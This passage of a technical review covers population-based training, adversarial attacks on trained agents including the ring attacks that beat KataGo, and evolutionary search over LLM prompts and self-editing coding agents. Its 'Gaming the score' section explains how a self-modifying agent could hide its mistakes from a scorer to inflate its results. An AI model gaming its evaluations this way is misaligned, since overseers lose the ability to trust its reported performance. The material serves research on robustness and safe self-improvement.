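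MF-PBT divides the 32 agents into four groups of eight, which compare their members every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. Within each group, the bottom quarter copies the top quarter as usual, while agents from other groups can replace those in the third quarter. If a better agent comes from a slower group, the faster group copies its weights and settings, because losing to a slower group suggests that the faster group's selection has been greedy. If the better agent comes from a faster group, the slower group copies only the weights and combines them with its own best member's settings, so that a learning rate that has collapsed in a fast group can't spread to a slow one.

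A simpler fix is to use a longer interval in ordinary PBT, which mostly beat random search in the same experiments. But it is hard to know which interval to use, since the best one was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah. MF-PBT did at least about as well as the best single interval without requiring a search for it.

Four groups need a fairly large population, though. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, wanted a method that works with a population of eight. They had already compared the earlier variants in *To be greedy, or not to be* (2025) and found that none was consistently best, partly because the results depended so much on the interval. Their new version, IPBT, starts with an interval of 1% of the training budget and doubles it at every restart. It restarts when the smoothed best score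 stops rising, or has risen by less than one standard deviation over a set number of rounds.

Restarting from scratch would throw away the training so far, and keeping the weights unchanged could leave the networks stuck. IPBT takes a middle course called shrink-perturb:

$$\theta_{\text{restart}} = 0.2\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \gamma\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{random}}$ is a newly initialised network and $\gamma$ sets the amount of noise. Half the population gets these weights and the other half starts with purely random ones. Unlike BG-PBT's distillation, the formula is the same for an image classifier and a walking robot. A Bayesian search, which learns from earlier restarts, picks starting hyperparameters for half of the members, and the rest draw theirs at random.

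On four image tasks and four control tasks, each method had eight members and a compute budget of eight full training runs. IPBT clearly outperformed five earlier variants with untuned intervals. Chebykin and colleagues then tried four intervals for each earlier variant on each task and kept the best, which gave those variants four times the compute. IPBT was still significantly better than all of them except BG-PBT, which scored slightly but not significantly higher. FIRE PBT came last, probably because eight members are too few to split into sub-populations.

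Chebykin and colleagues removed parts of IPBT one at a time and found that holding the interval constant made performance substantially worse. They ran these tests on four of the eight tasks in the main comparison, with different random seeds, so the default values may suit those tasks slightly better than new tasks.

### A theory of very large populations

PB2's theorem is about choosing settings and treats the weights as part of the background. Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, modelled both. In their version of PBT, the weights follow gradient descent with random noise, and from time to time a member is replaced by a copy of member $i$ with probability

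$$P(i) = \frac{e^{F_i}}{\sum_j e^{F_j}}$$

where $F_i$ is the fitness of member $i$. The copy keeps the weights and adds normally distributed noise to the hyperparameters. This is smoother than truncation selection, since any member can copy any other and good ones are merely more likely sources.

Borghi and colleagues first let the number of members go to infinity, which lets them track the density of the population over all possible weights and hyperparameters instead of individual networks. They prove that large finite populations approach this description. Next they assume that the weights change much faster than the hyperparameters. For each choice of hyperparameters, the weights then settle into a stable distribution around good solutions before selection has had much effect. The effective fitness of that choice is the average fitness over this distribution.

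Under these conditions, Borghi and colleagues prove that the population's mean setting approaches the best one exponentially fast if there is a single best setting and selection is strong enough. The result shows how mutation noise, diversity and selection pressure trade off. They also checked the approximations on small mathematical problems and a pole-balancing task.

The second assumption removes the problem that FIRE PBT and its successors are meant to solve. If networks always settle before selection acts, a comparison shows the long-run value of a setting, so PBT cannot be greedy. An equilibrium also doesn't depend on where training started, so inherited weights bring no lasting benefit and a constant setting is enough. In the example, the high rate would settle at a loss of 0.20 and the low rate at 0.02, so the low rate is the right choice under this assumption. But an engineer with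 five days cannot wait for the low-rate network to settle, so she needs to use the high rate first.

### Speech, self-driving cars and robot hands

Li and colleagues compared their controller-based version of PBT with other tuning methods on WaveNet, a speech-synthesis network. They searched only the learning rate, and every method had five workers and the same total number of worker-steps. PBT with five members gave the lowest loss. PBT with 20 members, simulated on the same five workers, did worse than grid search because each member had received less training.

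When Li and colleagues instead compared networks after equal numbers of training steps, ignoring the computation used by the other members, a population of 20 did best. They therefore recommend a small population for someone who needs one trained network soon, and a large one for someone who plans to reuse the schedule. The system supports reuse by replaying a lineage on new data.

PBT's lead over the two other adaptive methods in that comparison may partly reflect longer training. Those methods used trials of 10,000 steps and did not continue from earlier checkpoints, while a PBT network could accumulate up to 40,000 steps within a budget of 200,000 worker-steps. Grid search could train networks for just as long as PBT, so PBT's lead over grid search is better evidence that changing the learning rate helped.

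Waymo, the self-driving car company, worked with DeepMind to apply PBT to a network that draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. In July 2019 the companies reported 24% fewer false positives than with a hand-tuned network, with recall still high, and said PBT needed half the compute of a parallel random search. These figures come from a company announcement, not a paper with repeated runs. The companies also found that greedy selection eliminated networks that would have done well later. To counter this, they divided the population into niches, whose members competed only among themselves, and tried fitness sharing, which gives an advantage to networks that differ from the others.

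DexPBT, the decentralised system for simulated robot hands, uses a population mainly to explore. Its tasks include regrasping an object, throwing it and turning it to a required position, with one arm or two. An agent that never manages a proper grasp gets little useful experience, however good its learning rate. Petrenko and colleagues found that their population did significantly better than ordinary training. With rapid copying, the whole population soon builds on whatever its best agent has found, which is useful in such tasks but dangerous on Humanoid.

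## Searching for adversaries of trained policies

The methods in the last section are designed to raise an agent's score under its training conditions. An agent with a high average score can still fail badly in situations that were rare in training. To look for such situations, researchers freeze a trained agent, called the victim, so that it stops learning, and reward a second agent for making it fail. AlphaStar's main exploiters did much the same against agents that were still learning.

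Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the adversary, just as it can train a policy against the fixed opponents in PSRO. Training requires many games against the victim, but not access to the victim's weights.

### Winning by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration with simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies*. In one of their games, a two-legged runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The victims had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps, but each adversary trained for only 20 million. A normal blocker won 47% of games against the runner, while the adversary won 86%. The adversary lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without any contact.

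Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker, losing 78% of games, but it beat the adversary 99% of the time. So the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner saw. Unusual behavior alone was not enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games.

The attack was weaker in other games. In sumo wrestling, where the adversary loses immediately if it falls, it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary did worse than normal opponents. It also did poorly against four-legged wrestlers. Gleave and colleagues suspect this is because the victim's network receives fewer numbers describing the adversary's body (15 instead of 24).

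As a defence, the researchers trained the runner further against the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. When they repeated the attack, a new adversary won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner. The researchers suggested a variant of PBT that keeps adding new opponents to the pool.

### One adversary or several

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained an agent together with several adversaries to produce robot controllers that still work when the simulator's friction or robot weight is wrong. An adversary sees the same state as the agent and adds a small command to the agent's motor commands. The agent's commands lie between −1 and 1 and the adversary's between −0.25 and 0.25. The two are limited separately because a limit on their sum would let the agent cancel the adversary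 by always pushing as hard as possible.

The method is called RAP, for Robustness via Adversary Populations. With agent weights $\theta$ and adversary weights $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$, its objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \min_{\phi_1} \cdots \min_{\phi_n} \; \mathbb{E}_{i \sim U(1,n)}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t,\, a_t + \alpha b_t^i)\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's command, $b_t^i$ is that of adversary $i$, $\alpha$ sets the adversary's strength and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Training repeats three steps:

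1. At the start of each episode, draw one adversary, with equal chances for all $n$.
2. Run the whole episode with that adversary adding its commands. Its reward is the negative of the agent's.
3. After a batch of episodes, update the agent on all of them and each adversary only on those in which it acted.

Vinitsky and colleagues use the example of a robot learning to walk east in a side wind to explain the weakness of training against a single adversary. To illustrate with invented numbers, let the wind $w$ lie between −1 and 1, let the robot lean with force $c$, and let the penalty be $(w + c)^2$. If the adversary always blows at $w = 1$, the robot learns to lean at $c = -1$, which brings the penalty to zero. But the same lean gives a penalty of 1 when the air is still and 4 when the wind reverses. With two adversaries, one blowing at 1 and the other at −1, the average penalty is $1 +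 c^2$, so the robot does best by walking upright. If it starts leaning against one of them, the other can exploit the lean.

Oddly, the objective itself gives no reason to use more than one adversary. Each adversary affects only its own share of the average. If $J(\theta, \phi)$ is the agent's expected return against an adversary with weights $\phi$, then

$$\max_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\phi_i} J(\theta, \phi_i) = \max_\theta \min_\phi J(\theta, \phi)$$

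because all $n$ adversaries have the same problem to solve. A single perfect adversary would turn the wind as soon as the robot leaned. Any benefit from a population must therefore come from adversaries that learn slowly or get stuck, which makes it useful to have others that started elsewhere. This argument is not in the paper, but it fits with Vinitsky and colleagues' remark that they have no compelling theory of why several adversaries help.

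RAP's adversaries differ only because they start from different random weights and learn from different, noisy samples of episodes. The objective doesn't reward them for being different. RAP also leaves out PBT's exploit and explore steps. The copying in the exploit step would probably work against RAP's purpose by making the adversaries more alike.

### What RAP gained

Vinitsky and colleagues tested populations of three and five adversaries on three simulated robots, with ten random seeds per method. They tuned each method on robots with altered mass and friction, then tested it on eight new combinations in which some body parts had high friction and others low. One baseline, domain randomisation, trained the agent with masses and frictions drawn at random from the ranges used for tuning. The table shows the average reward on the eight tests.

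| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against three adversaries worked better than training against one on every robot, though by only 2% on Ant. Five adversaries did best on Half-Cheetah but no better than one on Ant. On Hopper, Vinitsky and colleagues tried up to 11 adversaries, and the test score rose up to three adversaries, then generally declined. The total number of training steps was fixed, so with 11 adversaries, each acted in only about one in 11 episodes. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to exploit these undertrained adversaries, but they did not establish this.

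The Hopper average obscures large differences between tests. On five of the eight tests, using three adversaries raised the reward from about 420 to about 2,200. On the other three tests, it raised the reward only from about 560 to 600, while domain randomisation reached nearly 1,700. Small pushes on the motors can imitate only some of the ways a robot may differ from its simulator.

Domain randomisation did badly on Half-Cheetah because the agent learned to do well only at low friction. With a better range of frictions, domain randomisation was the most robust method there too. RAP has the advantage of not requiring anyone to choose that range.

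Vinitsky and colleagues also tested adversaries from one training run against agents from another. Agents trained with one adversary did well against their own and very badly against the others. Agents trained with three did well against nearly all of them. However, each result for the agents trained with three is an average over three adversaries, which could hide one that beats the agent. The adversaries from other runs had also never trained against the agent they faced, and all of them were subject to the same limit on force. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) tests outside such limits, comparing methods trained with forces of up to 2.5 or 5 under forces of up to 6.

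### New attackers against a population-trained agent

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran the harder test by training an agent against a population, freezing the agent, and then training new adversaries against it. Despite the title, the opponents in their population differ only in their random seeds, and the paper describes no copying between them. Unlike in RAP, every opponent trained for as many steps as the agent, so using a population of $n$ took $n + 1$ times as many training steps as training the agent alone.

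In a game of laser tag, adversaries needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to outperform an agent trained by self-play for 25 million. They needed almost twice as many against an agent trained with 80 opponents. Training with those opponents therefore took the defender about two billion extra steps and added perhaps 15 million to the number an attacker needed. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Against self-play agents, the adversaries' results got worse after 20 million steps, which Czempin and Gleave attribute to unstable training.

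In their second game, however, which involves reaching a landmark and misleading an opponent, training against two opponents protected the agent as well as training against 16. Czempin and Gleave think the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, and that this may also be why RAP stopped improving at such small population sizes.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

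The robot victims were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from poor training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest public program for the board game Go. KataGo learns by self-play and chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Each position it examines when choosing a move is called a visit, and with a few thousand visits per move it is far stronger than any human.

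Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game while behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

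They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move and 72% at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

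Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings. The old adversary stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In the table, the adversary's compute includes the compute used to train the earlier network it started from.

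| Victim | Visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's GPU-days | Share of victim's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, a year of ring positions | 4,096 | 65% | 4,476 | 13% |
| The same, with a different kind of attack | 512 | 91% | 1,865 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 3,671 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 7,337 | 26% |
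| The same, new adversary | 512 | 81% | 1,401 | 5% |

(Wang and colleagues had put the first attack at 14% of KataGo's compute. The 10% uses a higher estimate of what KataGo cost to train.)

The nine-round defence was the most thorough. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved victim. The victim learned to beat each adversary it had met, but new adversaries still beat it. The procedure also made it weaker at ordinary Go, and the original KataGo won 66% of games against it.

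The defence did make attacks harder. The new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Still, training that adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, while the nine rounds had added about 6,600 GPU-days to KataGo's training.

Another possible explanation for the vulnerability was the type of network, so Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A ring attack beat it in 78% of games. They now suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots.

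The nine rounds did little about that, because they produced a single lineage of adversaries, each trained further from the previous one, and all of them attacked rings. The different kind of attack in the table, in which KataGo gives away two stones and cannot retake, came from restarting training at an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the ring attack. Both Go papers name PSRO and other population methods as possible defences, but neither reports training a Go program that way.

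### When the search finds nothing

A successful adversary proves that a weakness exists, at least for the tested amount of search and kind of access. Failure to find one is much harder to interpret. Tseng and colleagues define an agent's robustness as the least compute with which any training method could produce an adversary that beats it at a given rate. Call this $C^*$. A successful attack that costs $C$ shows that

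$$C^* \le C$$

A failed attack that uses resources $C$ does not show that $C^* > C$, because another method or random start might have succeeded with less.

Of the adversaries from the nine rounds, those from rounds five, six and eight had fairly poor win rates, which made their victims look robust. But the adversary from round nine beat all three victims, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had used it before the first known exploit of the ring.

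Repeating a failed search gives only limited evidence that a policy has no weakness. Suppose a method finds a weakness in 45% of runs. Five runs will all fail about 5% of the time, since $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. Five failures therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 45%. They give no information about a weakness that the method can never find. In Czempin and Gleave's landmark game, the standard attack failed completely until they let the players exchange meaningless messages, which a good player would ignore. The policy may have no weakness in the original game, or the attack may be too weak to find one.

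A report of a failed search is most useful if it gives how much compute the search used, how many independent starts it had, and what access the adversary had. It also helps to show that the same search succeeds against an undefended agent, as Czempin and Gleave did.

### Driving and walking

In Go, every loss is a real failure, but on a road another car can cause a crash that no driver could avoid. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that unconstrained adversaries tend to produce such unsolvable scenarios, and *RCG* (2025) criticizes methods that push too hard for near-collisions because they often produce unrealistic driving. An earlier defence, Adversarially Robust Control (2021), addressed the problem of unsolvable scenarios by limiting its adversaries to preventable collisions. According to Czempin and Gleave, it trained the driver against several adversaries that were learning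 at the same time, which makes it closely related to RAP.

Recent driving papers use the search's findings to train the driving policy. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, object that most stress tests happen after training and do not inform it, so they fine-tune the policy on the failures they generate. *PCASim* (2026) trains an adversarial car, freezes it, trains the policy against it and adds the resulting scenarios to a growing collection. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) keeps training the adversary so that the policy does not overfit to fixed attacks.

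An adversary that learns can still produce only a narrow range of attacks, so the driver also needs to be tested against adversaries it did not train with. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), one of the drivers crashed in 19% of scenarios with replayed traffic and in 20% to 32% of scenarios from four adversarial generators. The crash rate was highest against the adversary it had trained with.

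*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) trains one adversary against a four-legged walking robot's controller and, like RAP, rewards it with the negative of the victim's reward. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts the compute-intensive Go attacks with MADRID, which searches, without training an adversary, for a varied collection of game situations in which the victim plays badly.

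## Searching over the prompts and programs of language-model agents

The attackers in the last section searched for moves that beat a network with frozen weights. Developers of language-model agents often start with frozen weights too, but they search for a program that helps the network perform better. A large language model is a neural network that continues a text, and many developers can use the strongest models only over the internet, without access to the weights. To turn such a model into an agent, they write a harness, a program that gives the model instructions, carries out its actions and ends the task.

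### What remains to be changed

Once the model's weights are fixed, an agent's configuration is its harness. For an agent that repairs software, the harness includes a system prompt that gives standing instructions before every task, tools for opening files and running tests, and a memory that determines which earlier steps the model sees again. It also sets the order of model calls, so that one call might write a repair and another check it. All of this is text or code, so a program can edit it.

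If $J(\theta, h)$ is the average score of weights $\theta$ in harness $h$, the search is for

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; J(\theta, h)$$

with $\theta$ held constant. Fitness and selection work much as in PBT, but the explore step has to change. Nobody can multiply a paragraph by 0.8, and random edits to code mostly break it, so a language model writes the mutations. The child inherits text from its parent but no trained weights.

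Searching over prompts avoids one of PBT's difficulties. A PBT member's score reflects all its earlier training as well as its current settings, whereas a prompt's score depends only on the prompt, the model and chance. A finished prompt also works on its own, and developers can try it with another model. Greedy selection can still go wrong, because a program that scores badly may be one edit away from a very good one.

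### Prompts that rewrite prompts

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) stays close to PBT and shares two authors with the 2017 paper. Its population has 50 units. Each unit holds two task prompts, which the model applies to a question one after the other, and a mutation prompt, an instruction for rewriting task prompts. A unit's fitness is its accuracy on 100 random training questions. In every generation, the program pairs off all the units and overwrites each loser with a mutated copy of the winner. This is binary tournament selection, but no model weights are copied.

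If $P$ is a task prompt, $M$ a mutation prompt and $+$ joins two texts, then the basic mutation is

$$P' = \text{LLM}(M + P)$$

Promptbreeder also changes the mutation prompts, using a fixed instruction $H$ that asks the model to summarise and improve them:

$$M' = \text{LLM}(H + M)$$

Fernando and colleagues compare this to PBT, with mutation prompts taking the role of learning rates. Selection acts on mutation prompts only indirectly, because a unit's survival depends on the accuracy of its task prompts.

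Promptbreeder picks at random from nine mutation operators. Some of them show the model a list of the population's prompts and ask for another. When the researchers included the fitness values, the model mostly copied entries from the list. For one operator, they listed the prompts from worst to best but told the model the order was best to worst, because otherwise the new prompt was too similar to the last one in the list.

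A run lasts 20 to 30 generations. Scoring only the 25 new units in each generation, on 100 questions each, takes 50,000 to 75,000 questions in total, and the scores are still noisy. If one unit's true accuracy is 84% and another's is 80%, the worse one ranks higher almost a quarter of the time when they answer different questions.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Promptbreeder reached 83.9% with Google's PaLM 2-L model. OPRO, which rewrites prompts with a single fixed instruction, reached 80.2%, and the better of two hand-designed "plan and solve" prompts reached 60.5%. Promptbreeder's winning prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION" and contained no advice about mathematics, so the search seems to have found a quirk of PaLM 2-L.

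### Keeping prompts that are best at something

An accuracy figure tells the search that a prompt failed but not why. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use the rest of the record, including the model's reasoning, the results of its tool calls and any error messages. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Choose a parent from the pool of candidates.
2. Run it on a small batch of training tasks and save the record.
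3. Have a language model read the record, work out what went wrong and rewrite one of the parent's prompts.
4. Run the child on the same batch. If it beats its parent, add it to the pool and score it on a separate set of selection tasks.

GEPA chooses parents by their scores on individual selection tasks, not by their average. It finds the top-scoring candidates on each task and discards any that another candidate dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. It then draws a parent from the rest, with a probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each has the top score. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the selection tasks.

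Here is an invented example with three prompts and three tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Chance of being the parent, best average | Chance of being the parent, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0 | 2/3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 | 1/3 |

Selection by average keeps only A. GEPA keeps B and C as possible parents because B leads on two tasks and C on one. A child of B that also learned to do task 3 as well as C would average 0.87. A leads on no task, so it cannot become a parent, even though neither B nor C dominates it. A stays in the pool, though, and GEPA would return it if the search stopped now.

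The prompt with the highest average score can lose its place in this way only when tasks give partial credit. If every answer is either right or wrong, that prompt solves the most tasks and shares the top score on each one it solves. No other prompt can dominate it or have a better chance of becoming a parent.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's rule for choosing candidates with two alternatives on four tasks, using Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the best four.

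They also compared GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the model's weights. A rollout is one attempt at a task, and GRPO had 24,000 of them on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
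| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA's largest leads were on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the agent has to search for documents. The original HotpotQA prompt only instructed the model to produce a query. GEPA's version adds that the second search should look for what the first one missed. An instruction like this can help immediately, while GRPO has to reinforce the same behaviour through many successful attempts. On AIME-2025, GRPO was ahead by six points, or about two of the 30 problems.

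The prompts also worked on another model. Those written for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts that GEPA wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. (Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones turns the same search into a red-teaming tool.)

### An archive of agent programs

A prompt search leaves the rest of the harness as its designer wrote it. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) let a language model write the whole program. Their method, Meta Agent Search, uses GPT-4 to design agents that run on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The search starts from an archive of hand-designed agents, such as one that reasons step by step and one in which several copies of a model debate. Given the archive, GPT-4 describes a new idea and implements it as a Python function. It reviews the design twice for novelty and has up to five attempts to fix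 errors. The new agent then enters the archive along with its score on validation tasks.

The method has no separate step for selecting parents. Every design stays in the archive and GPT-4 can combine ideas from any of them, so GPT-4 itself selects what to build on. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) gives a more general form of the loop, with a separate step that selects which part of the archive to include in the designer model's input.

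Hu and colleagues ran the search for 30 iterations in each of four subjects:

| Subject | Best hand-designed agent | OPRO (prompts only) | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Maths | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| Mixed subjects | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The gains in reading and maths are large. In the other two subjects, the 95% confidence intervals of all three methods overlap. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer those questions, which a harness can supply only if it includes a way to look things up.

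On a set of small visual puzzles, the best discovered agent scored 13.7%, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-designed one. But Hu and colleagues picked their top agents by test accuracy, which favours agents that scored well by chance, and the test had only 60 puzzles. Their transfer results are more convincing. An agent the search found on one set of maths problems scored 69.5% on GSM8K, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent.

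### Agents that edit their own code

In Meta Agent Search, GPT-4 designs the agents but never improves as a designer during the search. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer evolve too. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming tasks instead.

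The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, made up of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tools for running commands and editing files. In each iteration, a parent agent analyses the logs of its test, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The program tests this child on 10 tasks, then on more if it does well. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Editing an agent is a programming task, so Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with better scores will also be better at improving itself.

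An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. A simplified version of this rule gives each agent a selection weight equal to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05, while an agent that solves 20% and has none gets 0.20. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection.

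The search ran for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. On the first, a set of real software problems called SWE-bench Verified, a run took about two weeks and the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The winning agent could view and replace parts of a file rather than the whole file. It also made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately started with a very simple agent, so some of the gain came from adding features that other coding agents already had.

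SWE-bench Verified has since proved flawed. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. The first and last agents used the same model, so prior exposure alone does not explain the rise in scores, but neither agent's score reliably measures programming ability.

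The other benchmark, Polyglot, covers several programming languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Part of the best-scoring agent's lead on the 50 tasks was probably luck.

Zhang and colleagues ran two simpler versions of the method for comparison. In one, the original agent did all the editing, as in Meta Agent Search, and progress soon slowed. The other had no archive and always edited the latest working agent, so a bad change made later improvements harder. Both finished with lower scores than the full method on both benchmarks. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. A search that always continued from the highest-scoring agent so far would have missed that path.

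Later systems change the parts that Zhang and colleagues left fixed. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by a measure of the whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. Like FIRE PBT's evaluators, this measure credits an ancestor for later results. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be edited.

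### Gaming the score

A search keeps whatever raises the score, and an agent that edits its own code has many ways to raise it. If a scorer looks for mistakes in a log that the agent's own code writes, an agent that stops recording its mistakes gets a perfect score. The parent rule then gives it more children than an agent that still records its mistakes but makes slightly fewer of them. PBT has a similar problem when it selects on an imperfect measure such as the Inception score, but a PBT member can change only a few numbers, not the code that produces the evidence.

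Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark doesn't measure properties such as safety, self-improvement could make an agent's faults worse over generations. They kept the archive and the rule for choosing parents outside the code that agents could edit, ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit, and recorded each change. They report no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour.

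These precautions limit the damage an agent can do, but they do not make the score accurate. The people running a search also need to keep the scorer and the evidence it uses out of the agent's reach. The highest-scoring agents need the closest inspection, because selection favours successfully gaming the score as much as real skill. A test not used in the search is a useful check. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2%, so its gains cannot all have come from exploiting SWE-bench.

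### Changing the harness and the weights together

If the model's weights are fixed, the search can only bring out abilities the model already has. A better retrieval tool, for example, doesn't help a model that cannot use the retrieved documents. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore alternates between training the model and searching for a harness. In the training phase, the model attempts each problem eight times and learns from its correct attempts. In the search phase, a language model reads the logs of earlier harnesses and writes new ones. The next round uses the harness that scores best on 256 training questions.

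Whether the harness or the weights mattered more depended on the task. When the model answered questions using a search engine, changing only the harness matched the best result from training only the weights, with 6% as many attempts. On competition maths, harness search alone scored 0.4% and training alone scored 15.4%. The untrained model almost always hit the length limit before giving an answer, and no harness could fix that. Harness search began to help after a short period of training.

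Kim and colleagues also varied how long each phase lasted:

| Schedule | Question answering | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| All the training, then all the harness search | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Alternating, 0.6 passes through the data and 6 search iterations | 48.3% | 24.8% |
| Alternating, 0.2 passes and 6 iterations | 50.1% | 28.3% |
| Alternating, switching when progress stops | 52.8% | 26.5% |

Finishing all the training before the search fits the model to a harness that the search then replaces. These scores are probably too high, because Kim and colleagues report each run's best score on the test set. They did this for every method, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

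The harness search also relies on a noisy score, since each candidate answers each of the 256 questions only once. At 25% accuracy, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, and the best of 18 equally good harnesses (six iterations of three) would score about five points above its true accuracy. In a maths run with only two iterations per phase, the search accepted a harness with a lucky score, the model adapted to it, and training became unstable. Kim and colleagues conclude that phases must be long enough to gather evidence. But a longer phase mainly adds candidates, and retesting the leading harness on new questions would reduce the effect of luck more directly.

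WHALE trains one model with one harness at a time. Lunjun Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, train one model with a population of system prompts. Their method, E-SPL, has the model attempt each problem several times under each of several prompts. Reinforcement learning compares each attempt's reward with the average under the same prompt, so the weights aren't reinforced just because a prompt made the problem easier. E-SPL also uses these attempts to rank the prompts, so it needs no separate evaluation.

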